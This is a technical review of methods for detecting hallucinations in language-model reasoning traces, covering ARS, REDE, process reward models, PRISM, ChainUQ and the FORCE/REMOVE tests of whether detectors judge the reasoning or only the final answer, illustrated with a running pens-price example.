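*Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* introduces a method, ARS, based on the idea that a small disturbance is more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. ARS adds random noise to the hidden state at the last token of the trace and lets the model continue to a new answer. The model then judges whether the new answer means the same as the original.

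The stability score is the probability that it does:

*α = Pr[the answer after adding noise δ agrees with the original answer]*

If the model first answered £6 and six disturbed runs give £6 five times and £8 once, the estimate is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Noise added before the model begins its answer could send the remaining reasoning in any direction, but after that point, the words already written limit what can follow. Moderate noise worked best, and too much made Qwen3-8B switch to Chinese in some answers.

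Repeating this for every new question would take a lot of computation, so ARS uses the disturbed answers only in training. It learns a single linear transformation of the answer's hidden state, trained to make the original answer's vector more similar to that of an agreeing answer than to those of disagreeing ones. In the example, training would pull the £6 vectors together and push the £8 vector away. This step needs no correctness labels. At test time, the model answers once, and an ordinary detector scores the transformed vector.

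The researchers tried several such detectors, including a supervised probe and Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which uses no labels and looks for a direction in the hidden states that separates true statements from their opposites. The table gives each detector's AUROC for Qwen3-8B before and after the transformation.

| Questions | CCS, original | CCS, ARS | Probe, original | Probe, ARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
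| TruthfulQA | 66.85 | 86.64 | 78.66 | 83.66 |
| TriviaQA | 59.24 | 88.54 | 86.64 | 91.62 |
| GSM8K | 57.98 | 90.37 | 77.88 | 89.88 |
| MATH-500 | 55.64 | 78.66 | 67.03 | 78.17 |

The headline result is 86.64% for CCS on TruthfulQA, a gain of almost 20 points, but CCS started out as a weak detector. The supervised probe gained 5 points on the same questions. The researchers also calculated the AUROC of CCS over pairs of differences between hidden states, so it may not be comparable with detectors that score one answer at a time.

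ARS is also sensitive to the temperature in its loss, which controls how strongly the loss responds to small differences in similarity. At a temperature of 0.1, CCS reached 86.64% on TruthfulQA, but the probe reached only 73.62%, which is worse than without ARS. At 0.5, the probe reached 83.66%, but CCS fell to 63.97%. The best figures for the two detectors therefore come from different versions of the transformation.

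A theorem in the ARS paper makes the method's main assumption explicit. It shows that a probe on the transformed vectors can have an error rate of at most

*C(1 − η) + e_α*

Here *C* is a constant and *η* is how often the transformation places an agreeing answer closer than a disagreeing one. The last term, *e_α*, is the lowest error rate achievable with the stability score alone. Better training can raise *η* but cannot reduce *e_α*.

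The stability score can miss stable mistakes. A little noise will probably not stop the model from answering £5 after trace C, so the score has the same weakness as token probabilities after a single trace. The researchers report that a threshold on the stability score alone correctly classified 80.7% of Qwen3-8B's GSM8K answers. This figure is hard to interpret on easy problems, because if the model is usually right, a detector that accepted every answer might do as well.

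### REDE: removing irrelevant and repeated steps

Fang and colleagues developed REDE (Reasoning Denoiser), a detector that shortens the trace before another detector scores it. REDE has to recognise which steps are useful, and attention worked better for this than the model's confidence, which was similar for informative and uninformative steps. The researchers measured how much the last token of the answer attended to each step and averaged the results over the labelled AIME traces.

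| Type of step | Average attention from the answer |
|---|---|
| Informative | 6.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Repeated | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| Irrelevant | 2.1 × 10⁻³ |

The attention to a step is the sum of the attention to its tokens, so longer steps tend to get more. Part of the difference could come from length.

REDE uses attention only as a training signal. In each training trace, it labels roughly the top fifth or quarter of steps by attention as useful, and the same share from the bottom as noise. It then trains a small network to transform the steps' hidden states so that useful steps form a tight cluster and noisy ones scatter around it. For a new trace, REDE measures each step's distance to its fifteenth-nearest neighbour and removes the most isolated steps. Removing 70% of the steps worked best with a supervised probe on TruthfulQA. That would leave about 20 of the 66 steps in an average Qwen3-8B trace.

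On the AIME traces, REDE's choices matched the human labels for 86% of the steps, compared with 73% if every step were called noise. Removing steps at random made detection worse, so shortening the trace is not enough to improve it. The table shows the effect of REDE on four detectors for Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA.

| Detector | Full trace | After REDE |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 68.63 | 87.32 |
| Supervised probe | 80.42 | 86.44 |
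| Perplexity | 58.17 | 63.46 |
| Stated certainty | 50.37 | 61.10 |

The best result was 87.32%, compared with 81.92% for ARS in the same tests. CCS again gained the most, and the supervised probe improved by 6 points. Removing steps based directly on their attention, without the trained network, raised the probe to 84.97%. One existing method for shortening traces raised it to 87.31%, slightly more than REDE did, but helped CCS less. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from removing clutter from the traces, and less from how REDE removes it.

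In one of Fang and colleagues' examples, an arithmetic error in an 84-step trace led to a wrong answer. The probe gave the full trace a risk of 0.41, which rose to 0.86 after REDE removed 70% of the steps. In another example, the risk for a correct but long-winded solution fell from 0.77 to 0.28.

### Judging the steps or judging the answer

RHD and streaming detection are designed to assess the reasoning itself, by finding shallow steps or the point where the trace goes wrong. ARS and REDE use the reasoning to assess the answer. The ARS researchers contrast their method with work that checks the validity of each step, and describe the trace as "a *conditioning context*" for the answer. Fang and colleagues define their task as deciding whether the final answer is truthful.

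Using the trace this way is legitimate. A customer who asks what twelve pens cost only needs to know whether £6 is right. Anything that helps predict this is useful, including how easily noise changes the answer, and the answer label is the right standard for success.

But a low risk score from ARS or REDE is evidence about the £6 answer, not the working. An ideal version of either detector would give trace B a low score, because its answer is right. REDE might even remove the step that contains an error, if the answer's attention to such steps was low in training. This doesn't harm the customer, but it matters to anyone who reuses the reasoning, such as a student who copies the method or a developer who trains another model on the trace.

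Sun and colleagues tried something close to the developer's case. They collected traces that had all led to right answers, used RHD to choose which ones to train a smaller model on, and compared the results with training on randomly chosen traces. The model trained on RHD's selection scored higher in seven of ten comparisons, lower in two and the same in one. Every trace had led to a right answer, so if the advantage is real, RHD must have selected for something other than correct answers. But most of the differences were small, and nobody checked whether the selected traces contained fewer invalid steps.

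The main tests of RHD and streaming detection are less informative about this, because both sets of labels depend on the final answer. ReTruthQA marks a trace as hallucinated when its continuations reach wrong answers, and the last streaming label must match the answer label. A detector could score well on either test without detecting an invalid step in a trace like B. Testing for this would require step labels from someone who had not seen whether the answer was right.

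## Checking each step for validity

A process reward model scores each step of a solution for correctness. Developers use these models mainly to reward good steps in training or to choose among sampled solutions, but the same scores can flag a suspect trace. A process reward model needs only the text of the trace, unlike the detectors in the previous section, which need the internal states of the model they check.

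*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a process reward model as a function that takes a solution of *k* steps and returns *k* scores between 0 and 1. Each score measures whether a step is correct and follows from the steps before it. An outcome reward model instead gives a single score to the finished solution.

Trace B of the pens example, in which two errors cancel out, is a hard case for testing these models. A perfect outcome model would accept it because its final answer is correct. Grading by the answer label would then count a perfect process reward model as wrong for flagging the two faulty steps.

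### Where the step labels come from

Process reward models learn from solutions with labelled steps. The most direct way to get these labels is to have people mark each step, as in PRM800K, a public set of mathematics solutions, but this is slow and expensive.

A language model can also judge the steps. Zeng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct look for the first bad step in solutions to college-level questions from 14 subjects. The prompt defined good and bad steps and included the correct answer. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 83% of the labels on solutions the judge had passed and 70% on those it had faulted. When they removed the definitions and the correct answer together, agreement fell to 7% and 62%. It is therefore unclear which mattered more, but a judge that depends on the correct answer may be working backwards from it.

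The third method samples continuations, much as Sun and colleagues did to label ReTruthQA. A model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the label depends on how many attempts reach the known answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used eight continuations per step. They tried two kinds of label: a "hard" label that marks a step as correct if any continuation succeeds, and a "soft" label equal to the share that succeed. For trace B, the counts might look like this:

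| Step | Valid? | Continuations that reach £6 | Hard label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve pens cost £8 | yes | 7 of 8 | 1 | 0.875 |
| A quarter of 8 is 3 | no | 2 of 8 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 8 − 3 = 6 | no | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 |

Every step gets a hard label of 1, and the false subtraction gets the highest soft label because the model has written down the right price by then. These labels measure the chance of reaching the right answer from each step. Zhang and colleagues call a model that predicts this chance a value model, whereas a process reward model should judge whether the current step is correct. The labels can also be too harsh, because a sound step in a hard problem gets a low label if the model that continues from it usually fails.

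Zhang and colleagues compared the three methods by training a checker on each type of label and testing it in two ways. On ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions marked by people, the checker must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the checker's accuracies on flawed and sound solutions, so a checker that accepts every solution gets 0. In the best-of-8 test, the checker picks one of eight sampled solutions and is scored only on whether its final answer is correct.

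| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Judging model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The checker trained on human labels was the best at checking steps, despite using less than a third of the data, but the worst at choosing answers. The differences in best-of-8 are small, though, and a majority vote among the eight answers beat all three checkers, at 66.2%. The advantage of human labels on ProcessBench came from harder problems. The checker trained on them scored 50.7 on OlympiadBench, compared with 19.4 for the one trained on continuation labels, but 68.2 compared with 74.0 on GSM8K. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), a checker trained on continuation labels averaged 27.7 on ProcessBench, below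 the alternatives.

For their final models, Zhang and colleagues kept only solutions where the continuations and a judging model agreed on where the error was. About 40% of the data passed this filter, and models trained on it did about as well on ProcessBench as models trained on all of the judge's labels.

### From step scores to one score

To get one score per trace, an operator has to combine the step scores. Suppose trace B has four steps, ending with "the price is £6", and a good checker scores them 0.9, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, where 1 means certainly correct.

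| Rule | Calculation | Trace score |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | lowest of the four | 0.1 |
| Product | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.016 |
| Average | 2.1 / 4 | 0.525 |
| Last step | score of "the price is £6" | 0.9 |

The minimum and the product are clearly low enough to reject the trace. The average is inconclusive, and twenty more steps at 0.9 would raise it to 0.84, hiding the errors. The product can make a long trace look risky even when nothing in it is wrong, since twenty sound steps at 0.95 each multiply to 0.36.

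The last-step rule accepts the trace even though the checker found both errors, because the rule uses only the score of the step containing the answer. A stricter checker might also give a low score to a final step that rests on earlier mistakes, but the rule doesn't require this.

Using the last step's score as the score for the whole solution suits checkers trained on sampled continuations, because each of their scores estimates the chance of a right answer and the last one takes in every step. In best-of-8 tests, Zhang and colleagues found that the last score beat the minimum and the product for these checkers, but did worse than both for checkers trained on human or judge labels. They note that relying on the last score departs from the original purpose of a process reward model.

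### Right answers with flawed steps

Traces like B occur in practice. Zhang and colleagues had people check a random sample of solutions in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct had reached the right answer. A substantial share contained flawed steps, and the share was larger for harder problems.

ProcessBench contains 521 solutions of this kind. Seven process reward models from other groups found the error in only 9.7% to 27.8% of them, averaged over the benchmark's four sources of problems. Zhang and colleagues' final models found it in 53.9% with 7 billion parameters and 58.1% with 72 billion. The training labels made a large difference. Two checkers built on the same 7-billion-parameter model found 38.2% of the errors when trained on PRM800K and 3.8% when trained on Math-Shepherd, a public set of continuation labels. These averages are rough, because the seven GSM8K cases count as much as the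 259 from Omni-MATH.

In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a panel of four open models look for defects in 1,920 traces that Nemotron-3-super had written for the 30 problems of AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. The panel found at least a minor defect in 97% of the traces with wrong answers (372 of 384), but also in 33% of those with right answers (505 of 1,536). Defects that the panel considered fatal averaged 2.31 per trace with a wrong answer and 0.17 per trace with a right answer.

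If scored against the answer label, all 505 would count as false alarms. Some probably are, since nobody checked the panel's verdicts on these traces by hand. But others may be real errors that did not change the answer, and the answer label cannot distinguish these from false alarms.

### Drift towards the final answer

Developers often compare versions of a process reward model by their best-of-*N* scores, where *N* is the number of sampled solutions. This favours a version that accepts trace B over one that rejects it. Zhang and colleagues argue that selecting models this way has made them behave more like outcome models.

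Their main evidence is the position of the lowest step score, which matters most whether a solution's score is the minimum or the product of its step scores. A model that judges the reasoning should often give its lowest score to a step in the middle. Four of the models they tested, including Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B, gave it to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. The share was much lower for their own two models.

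The pattern is real, but its cause is less certain. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B was trained on continuation labels, and in a solution that ends in a wrong answer, the chance of success is lowest at the last step. The labels could therefore produce the same pattern without any selection on best-of-N scores. Researchers would have to train one model on fixed labels and compare the versions that each test selects to separate the two explanations.

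A model's name is also a poor guide to what it evaluates. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B is an outcome reward model, but it reached 38.9 on ProcessBench when Zhang and colleagues had it score each partial solution separately. Several process reward models scored lower, although they were much smaller.

### PRISM: when checkers pass too many errors

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses "false positive" to mean an invalid step that the checker accepts, which in hallucination detection would be a missed error rather than a false alarm. On PRMBench, a benchmark made by inserting errors into correct solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (the smaller of Zhang and colleagues' two final models) accepted 69.3% of the invalid steps and rejected only 4.3% of the valid ones. GPT-4o accepted about 42% of the invalid steps. GenPRM-7B accepted only 26%, but it also rejected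 almost half of the valid ones.

Agrawal and colleagues blame the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the solutions are correct throughout, because a solution with one error usually contains many correct steps. A model that learns to label each step separately can do well on such data by accepting too many steps.

Their remedy, PRISM, trains the checker on pairs of possible next steps, one right and one wrong, that follow the same text. The loss is

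*L = −ln σ(r₊ − r₋)*

where *r₊* and *r₋* are the scores of the right and wrong steps, and σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Suppose the text so far is "twelve pens cost £8", and the checker gives "a quarter of 8 is 2" a score of 0.85 and "a quarter of 8 is 3" a score of 0.80. The gap is 0.05 and the loss is 0.67. If training widens the gap to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.44. Only the gap matters, so the checker cannot reduce the loss by raising all of its scores.

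PRM800K yields about 26,000 such pairs. The researchers increase the total to about 220,000 by taking a later step from the same solution and treating it as a wrong next step. For example, "8 − 2 = 6" would count as wrong immediately after "twelve pens are four lots of three", although the arithmetic is correct. These added pairs teach the checker to reject steps that come too early, even when they are true. The researchers then train the checker on pairs with a wide gap before pairs with a narrow one, and leave out those that it ranks in the wrong order.

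With PRISM, the checker accepted 47.1% of the invalid steps on PRMBench instead of 69.3%, but it rejected 12.7% of the valid ones instead of 4.3%. The extra data alone do not explain the change, since a checker trained on the augmented data in the ordinary way still accepted 67.0% of the invalid steps. The checker also became stricter on ProcessBench, but its overall score hardly improved. On the OlympiadBench problems, it found the error in 58.5% of flawed solutions, up from 54.6%, but accepted only 72.6% of sound ones, down from 85.5%, and its F1 fell from 66.7 to 64.8.

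Agrawal and colleagues consider this a good trade because false positives limit the accuracy best-of-N can reach. If a share *p* of sampled solutions is correct, and the checker accepts all of those and a share *α* of the wrong ones, the accuracy of the chosen solution approaches *p / (p + (1 − p)α)* as the number of samples grows. With *p* = 0.5, this limit is 71% for *α* = 0.4 and 83% for *α* = 0.2. If *α* is 0, more samples can make up for rejected correct solutions. But real checkers make both kinds of error, so rejecting correct solutions lowers the limit too.

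PRISM improved accuracy in the paper's best-of-N and guided-search tests, but those tests count right answers, so they cannot show whether the chosen solutions had fewer invalid steps.

### ChainUQ: adding a step check to confidence

*ChainUQ* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines a step check with the model's internal confidence. The detector needs only one trace and works in two stages. First, a small network takes the hidden states of the whole trace as input, with the tokens of the final conclusion marked, and estimates the probability that the answer is right.

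In the second stage, another language model, Mistral-Small-24B, checks whether each intermediate claim has support in the supplied text, fits with the preceding steps and helps to justify the conclusion. A calibrator then makes a second confidence estimate from the results of these checks, the internal confidence, token probabilities, the length of the reasoning and a measure of difficulty. The final confidence is a weighted average of the internal confidence and the second estimate, followed by a small correction. If the internal confidence is 0.8 and the second estimate is 0.3 with a weight of 0.6, the average is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.5.

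The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. The "Without step check" results use isotonic regression, a standard method that adjusts only the internal confidence.

| Questions | AUROC, best rival | AUROC, ChainUQ | Brier, without step check | Brier, full calibrator |
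|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.749 | 0.759 | 0.157 | 0.049 |
| MuSiQue | 0.624 | 0.625 | 0.224 | 0.159 |
| StrategyQA | 0.726 | 0.751 | 0.111 | 0.109 |
| bAbI | 0.644 | 0.658 | 0.197 | 0.148 |

The AUROC gains are small and seem to come from the first stage alone, because a Brier score as low as 0.049 would normally come with an AUROC much higher than 0.759. They are therefore weak evidence about the step check. The calibrator's gains are much larger, except on StrategyQA, where the Brier score barely changed.

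The researchers' grading method might explain this exception. StrategyQA has yes-or-no answers that a program can match exactly. On the other three datasets, Mistral-Small-24B graded both the steps and the final answers. Yu, Xu and colleagues excluded its answer grades from the calibrator's input, and labels from larger judge models matched its labels more than 90% of the time for both steps and answers. Even so, one model's grades for a trace and its answer are likely to be correlated. The main ablation removes parts of the first network, so it does not isolate the effect of the step check either.

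ChainUQ also learns to predict whether the answer is right. For trace B, the judge should object to both faulty steps, but the calibrator will lower its confidence only to the extent that such objections were associated with wrong answers in its training data.

### How well current models find wrong steps

Many papers still report ProcessBench scores, but those scores no longer show how good the best checkers are. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) reported an average F1 of 75.8 for a 14-billion-parameter process reward model. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had already reached 78.3 in January 2025, when OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 simply by reading the solutions. GPRM judges each step with the later steps in view, so it can recognise a detour that the model goes on to correct. In the paper's analysis, this reduced the share of cases in which the checker misplaced the first error from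 37.6% to 15.7%. It also means the checker can see the final answer while it judges the earlier steps.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a much harder test built from recent olympiad problems. Mathematical experts spent over 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the problems are open-ended, so a checker usually cannot rely on a short final answer. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify.

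The table gives scores for judging every step. Each score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on valid steps and the accuracy on invalid steps. Random guessing would score 50.

| Checker | Score on Hard2Verify | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | Pandit and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 | Wang, Singh and colleagues |
| Panel of three GPT-OSS-120B instances | 82.3 | Wang, Singh and colleagues |
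| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 | Wang, Singh and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5 | Wang, Singh and colleagues |
| GLM-5.2 | 69.4 | Wang, Singh and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | Pandit and colleagues |

The two groups used different prompts, and GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 with the simpler one from Pandit and colleagues. The closed models are at least a generation old, so the best current score is probably higher. The weaker general-purpose models that Pandit and colleagues tested failed by accepting nearly every step, much like the checkers in the PRISM study.

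In the panel, three instances of one open model list defects independently and then debate them. Most of the gain comes from pooling the lists, because each instance misses errors that another finds. The panel cost about a sixth as much to run as Claude Opus 4.6. It scored only 61.5 on DeltaBench, which has long traces on science, programming and general reasoning as well as mathematics. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.4.

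Checkers trained on mathematics also transfer poorly to other subjects. Zeng and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM to weight the votes of 16 sampled answers. This raised accuracy over an unweighted vote by 4.8 percentage points in mathematics, but by less than 0.4 in law, history and philosophy. Researchers have since built step-level tests for other kinds of work, including *AgentProcessBench* (2026) for models that use tools. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports a best score of 62.23 on VisualProcessBench, which covers problems with images.

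## Does the detector read the reasoning or the answer? Two tests

Some process reward models often give their lowest score to the step that contains the final answer, and all four components of RACE depend on the answer. A high AUROC therefore does not show that such a detector scores the reasoning rather than just the answer.

An endpoint cue is any information about the final answer that a detector can use without judging the reasoning. It can be the answer itself, its wording, or whether the output contains an answer. In the pens example, £8 is an endpoint cue for a detector that compares it with the answers from nine other samples, most of which are £6. The presence of the words "Final Answer:" is another, because an output that reaches its length limit before those words usually counts as wrong.

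A detector is trace-faithful if its score depends on the reasoning body, so the score stays informative when someone changes or deletes the endpoint cues. The term applies only to the detector, and the trace may still be an inaccurate record of how the model reached its answer.

Similar cues have inflated results for detectors that score ordinary answers. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined six benchmarks and found that four put both a correct and a hallucinated answer into the prompt. On one of these, HaluEval, a score based only on the answers' wording had an AUROC of 0.98. On the two benchmarks where models answer freely, most of the 22 detectors tested were close to chance. Two supervised probes, one of them the researchers' own, reached about 0.91 on HaluBench, but no detector clearly beat chance on RAGTruth.

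### The argument behind FORCE and REMOVE

Zollicoffer and colleagues designed two tests to show whether a detector is trace-faithful. FORCE replaces the final answer in every sampled output with the correct one and states it in a standard form. REMOVE deletes the lines that give the final answer. FORCE requires the correct answer, so it can be used to evaluate detectors but not to detect hallucinations on new questions.

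The argument for the tests has three premises:

1. The detector claims to judge the reasoning body.
2. FORCE and REMOVE leave the reasoning body unchanged, so they neither repair a flawed derivation nor damage a valid one.
3. Every output keeps its original label, so an output that was wrong before the edit still counts as wrong afterwards.

A detector that separates right from wrong outputs by their reasoning should therefore still do so after either edit. If its AUROC changes a lot, it must have used something that the edit changed.

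### Four benchmarks, five models and eight detectors

The researchers tested Gemma-3-27B, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-3-70B, Nemotron-30B and Amazon's Nova Pro. Each model answered every question ten times, with a limit of 2,048 tokens. The temperature was 0.3, a low setting that makes the choice of tokens less random and the samples more alike. On three of the four benchmarks, the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and then a last line beginning "Final Answer:".

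The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, MATH-500, the object-swapping puzzles of BBH-Tracking, and a subset of CausalT5K, in which the model judges whether a causal claim is valid. The paper calls this subset D6 (environment and climate) in its text but D4 in its results tables.

All eight detectors used the same ten samples. Three of the detectors were semantic entropy, RACE and the researchers' own detector, TRACT. Two others were answer repetition, which measures how many samples give the same answer, and non-contradiction, which uses a language-inference model to look for conflicts between samples. The remaining three compare the samples' embeddings.

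The table shows some of the results, with the AUROC as a percentage under FORCE and then under REMOVE.

| Questions | Model | Answer repetition | Semantic entropy | Non-contradiction | RACE | TRACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH-Tracking | Gemma-3-27B | 50.00 / 59.72 | 50.00 / 62.19 | 67.02 / 68.01 | 76.17 / 54.67 | 77.03 / 77.03 |
| | Nemotron-30B | 50.00 / 60.80 | 50.00 / 60.80 | 55.90 / 52.73 | 27.56 / 76.16 | 84.05 / 84.05 |
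| | Nova Pro | 50.00 / 34.72 | 50.00 / 34.57 | 45.35 / 44.93 | 40.91 / 46.64 | 44.59 / 44.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-3-27B | 50.00 / 50.00 | 50.00 / 50.00 | 56.29 / 55.59 | 24.28 / 59.01 | 73.93 / 73.93 |
| MATH-500 | GPT-OSS-120B | 50.00 / 58.04 | 50.00 / 77.40 | 65.14 / 65.46 | 56.87 / 63.81 | 69.35 / 69.73 |
| | Llama-3-70B | 50.00 / 53.80 | 50.00 / 60.73 | 63.98 / 64.60 | 63.98 / 75.94 | 67.46 / 75.60 |
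| CausalT5K | GPT-OSS-120B | 50.00 / 50.00 | 50.00 / 39.27 | 50.00 / 59.46 | 60.00 / 55.72 | 70.34 / 70.34 |

RACE was the least predictable. Its scores under FORCE and REMOVE differed by about 12 points on average across all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and the direction of the difference varied. On BBH-Tracking, RACE did much better under FORCE with Gemma-3-27B but much better under REMOVE with Nemotron-30B.

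After FORCE, RACE tended to rank wrong outputs on GPQA Diamond as safer than correct ones, giving an AUROC of 24.28. Reversing that ranking would give an AUROC of 75.72, so RACE's scores still contained a lot of information about which outputs were wrong.

TRACT had the highest AUROC of the eight detectors in 17 of the 20 combinations under FORCE and in 14 under REMOVE. But a detector can be stable and still inaccurate. With Nova Pro on BBH-Tracking, TRACT scored 44.59, which is below chance, under both tests.

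Non-contradiction was also stable, with its two scores never differing by more than 3.2 points outside CausalT5K. It was fairly informative on MATH-500, where it scored between about 64 and 73, but mostly close to chance on GPQA Diamond. Cosine similarity between embeddings averaged 69.6 under FORCE and 72.2 under REMOVE on MATH-500, slightly below TRACT's 71.7 and 73.8. General text-similarity measures can therefore keep much of their signal without the original answers.

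The results have no confidence intervals, and some of them may depend on only a few wrong answers. If a model got 10 of 250 questions wrong, for example, a detector that guessed at random would have an average AUROC of 50, with a standard error of about 9 points. The largest changes in RACE's scores are probably too big to be sampling noise, but many smaller differences in the table could be.

### Why some scores are exactly 50

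Answer repetition and semantic entropy scored exactly 50.00 under FORCE for every model and benchmark. This follows from their definitions. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, give the formulas for a main answer *y* and *m* other samples *ỹⱼ*:

*EMR = (1/m) Σⱼ 1(y = ỹⱼ)*

*NSN = 1 − SE / ln(m + 1)*

The exact-match rate (EMR) is the share of the other samples that match the main answer. Normalised semantic negentropy (NSN) rescales the semantic entropy *SE* so that 1 means full agreement.

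Suppose the main answer to the pens question is £6, and the nine other samples give £6 five times, £5 three times and £8 once. EMR is 5/9, or 0.56, and NSN is 1 − 0.90/2.30, or 0.61. After FORCE, all ten answers are £6, so both scores are 1. Both scores are also 1 for every other question in the benchmark, so every right output ties with every wrong one and the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

The result was predictable without the experiment, because the two scores are supposed to measure answers. It confirms that they depend on answers and does not expose a hidden weakness. It would matter more for a detector presented as judging reasoning.

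The researchers must have applied semantic entropy to the extracted answers, because it scored exactly 50 under FORCE. Semantic entropy can also compare whole outputs, but FORCE leaves differences in the reasoning, so whole outputs would not all have tied. Non-contradiction also scored exactly 50.00 under FORCE for all five models on CausalT5K, though not on the other benchmarks, which suggests that it too compared only the answers there.

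This makes the results under REMOVE harder to interpret. On MATH-500, semantic entropy rose from 50.00 to 77.40 for GPT-OSS-120B and to 79.72 for Nemotron-30B. Zollicoffer and colleagues take such shifts as evidence that a detector responds to the format or availability of the answer. But once the announcement is gone, the detector must be comparing either answers left elsewhere in the trace, which would make them right, or the reasoning itself, in which case a high score would show that the reasoning contains useful information. The published figures do not distinguish these cases.

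### Why TRACT hardly changes

TRACT already discards the lines that announce the answer, which are the lines that FORCE changes and REMOVE deletes. TRACT is therefore stable largely because of its design. A detector that deleted the announcement and then counted words would be just as stable.

The tests are more informative where TRACT does change. The paper's tables on combining detectors include TRACT's AUROC on the original outputs for comparison. The table averages results across the five models.

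| Questions | Original | FORCE | REMOVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH-Tracking | 63.9 | 63.9 | 63.9 |
| CausalT5K | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 70.7 | 68.1 | 69.3 |
| MATH-500 | 78.9 | 71.7 | 73.8 |

On BBH-Tracking and CausalT5K, TRACT's score for every model is the same on the original outputs, under FORCE and under REMOVE. On MATH-500, TRACT lost about 7 points under FORCE and 5 under REMOVE. The drops were larger for GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-30B. For GPT-OSS-120B, TRACT's AUROC fell from 81.32 on the original outputs to 69.35 under FORCE and 69.73 under REMOVE, a loss of over a third of its advantage over guessing in each test. For Nemotron-30B, it fell from 76.42 to 67.06 under FORCE and 62.69 under REMOVE.

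One likely explanation is that models do not always give answers to mathematics problems in a form that TRACT recognises. If a trace ends with a formula in a box, TRACT may keep that line when it scores the original output. Its measure of how much the last steps differ would then partly measure whether the answers differ. FORCE and REMOVE would take this information away. Consistent with this explanation, the block of features that includes this measure was TRACT's strongest on MATH-500. The two analyses may instead have used slightly different sets of questions, although the exact matches on BBH-Tracking and CausalT5K make this less likely.

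### The pens example under both tests

The argument for the tests also relies on an unstated premise that the answer label matches the quality of the reasoning. In the pens example, trace A is sound, B contains two errors that cancel out, C reaches £5, and D has sound working but gives £8 as its answer. Only C and D are labelled "wrong", so the label doesn't match the reasoning in B or D.

After FORCE, all four traces give £6 as the answer. Trace C now contradicts itself, because its working ends with "8 − 3 = 5". Trace D becomes identical to trace A but keeps its "wrong" label, so no detector can separate them. After REMOVE, A and D are again identical, and C still ends with "8 − 3 = 5".

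The table gives the AUROC of four imaginary detectors on these traces. Each assigns a risk of 1 to the traces it flags and 0 to the others. The detectors that look for £6 are given the correct price in advance.

| What the detector checks | Original | FORCE | REMOVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the announced answer is £6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Whether every step and the announcement are valid | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
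| Whether the announcement matches the end of the working | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Whether the working ends in 6 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The detector that checks everything makes no mistakes, yet its AUROC falls after FORCE. On the original traces, it flags B, C and D. This ranks C and D above A and ties them with B, scoring three points out of four. After FORCE, there is nothing wrong with D, so the detector flags only B and C. C still ranks above A and ties with B, but D now ties with A and ranks below B, so the score drops to two out of four.

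In contrast, the detector that checks only whether the working ends in 6 keeps the same score in both tests, although it checks none of the steps. It would also miss both errors in trace B.

A different problem is that FORCE can give a detector a new cue that appears mainly in wrong outputs. The detector that compares the announcement with the working does as well after FORCE as before, but for different reasons. Before FORCE, it catches D, whose announcement does not match its working. Afterward, it catches C, where FORCE created the mismatch.

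RACE could use this cue, because one of its components measures how well the main trace predicts the sampled answers. After FORCE, every sampled answer is correct, and a trace that leads to a wrong answer should predict the correct one badly. This may explain RACE's score of 76.17 on BBH-Tracking with Gemma-3-27B. But the same cue should have helped on GPQA Diamond, where RACE scored only 24.28 with the same model. Running the tests on each component separately would help explain the difference.

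These problems matter less when most wrong answers come from bad reasoning. If a benchmark contained only traces like A and C, the detector that checks every step would score 1 before and after both edits. The tests work best on such data, but they still cannot distinguish this detector from the one that only looks for a 6.

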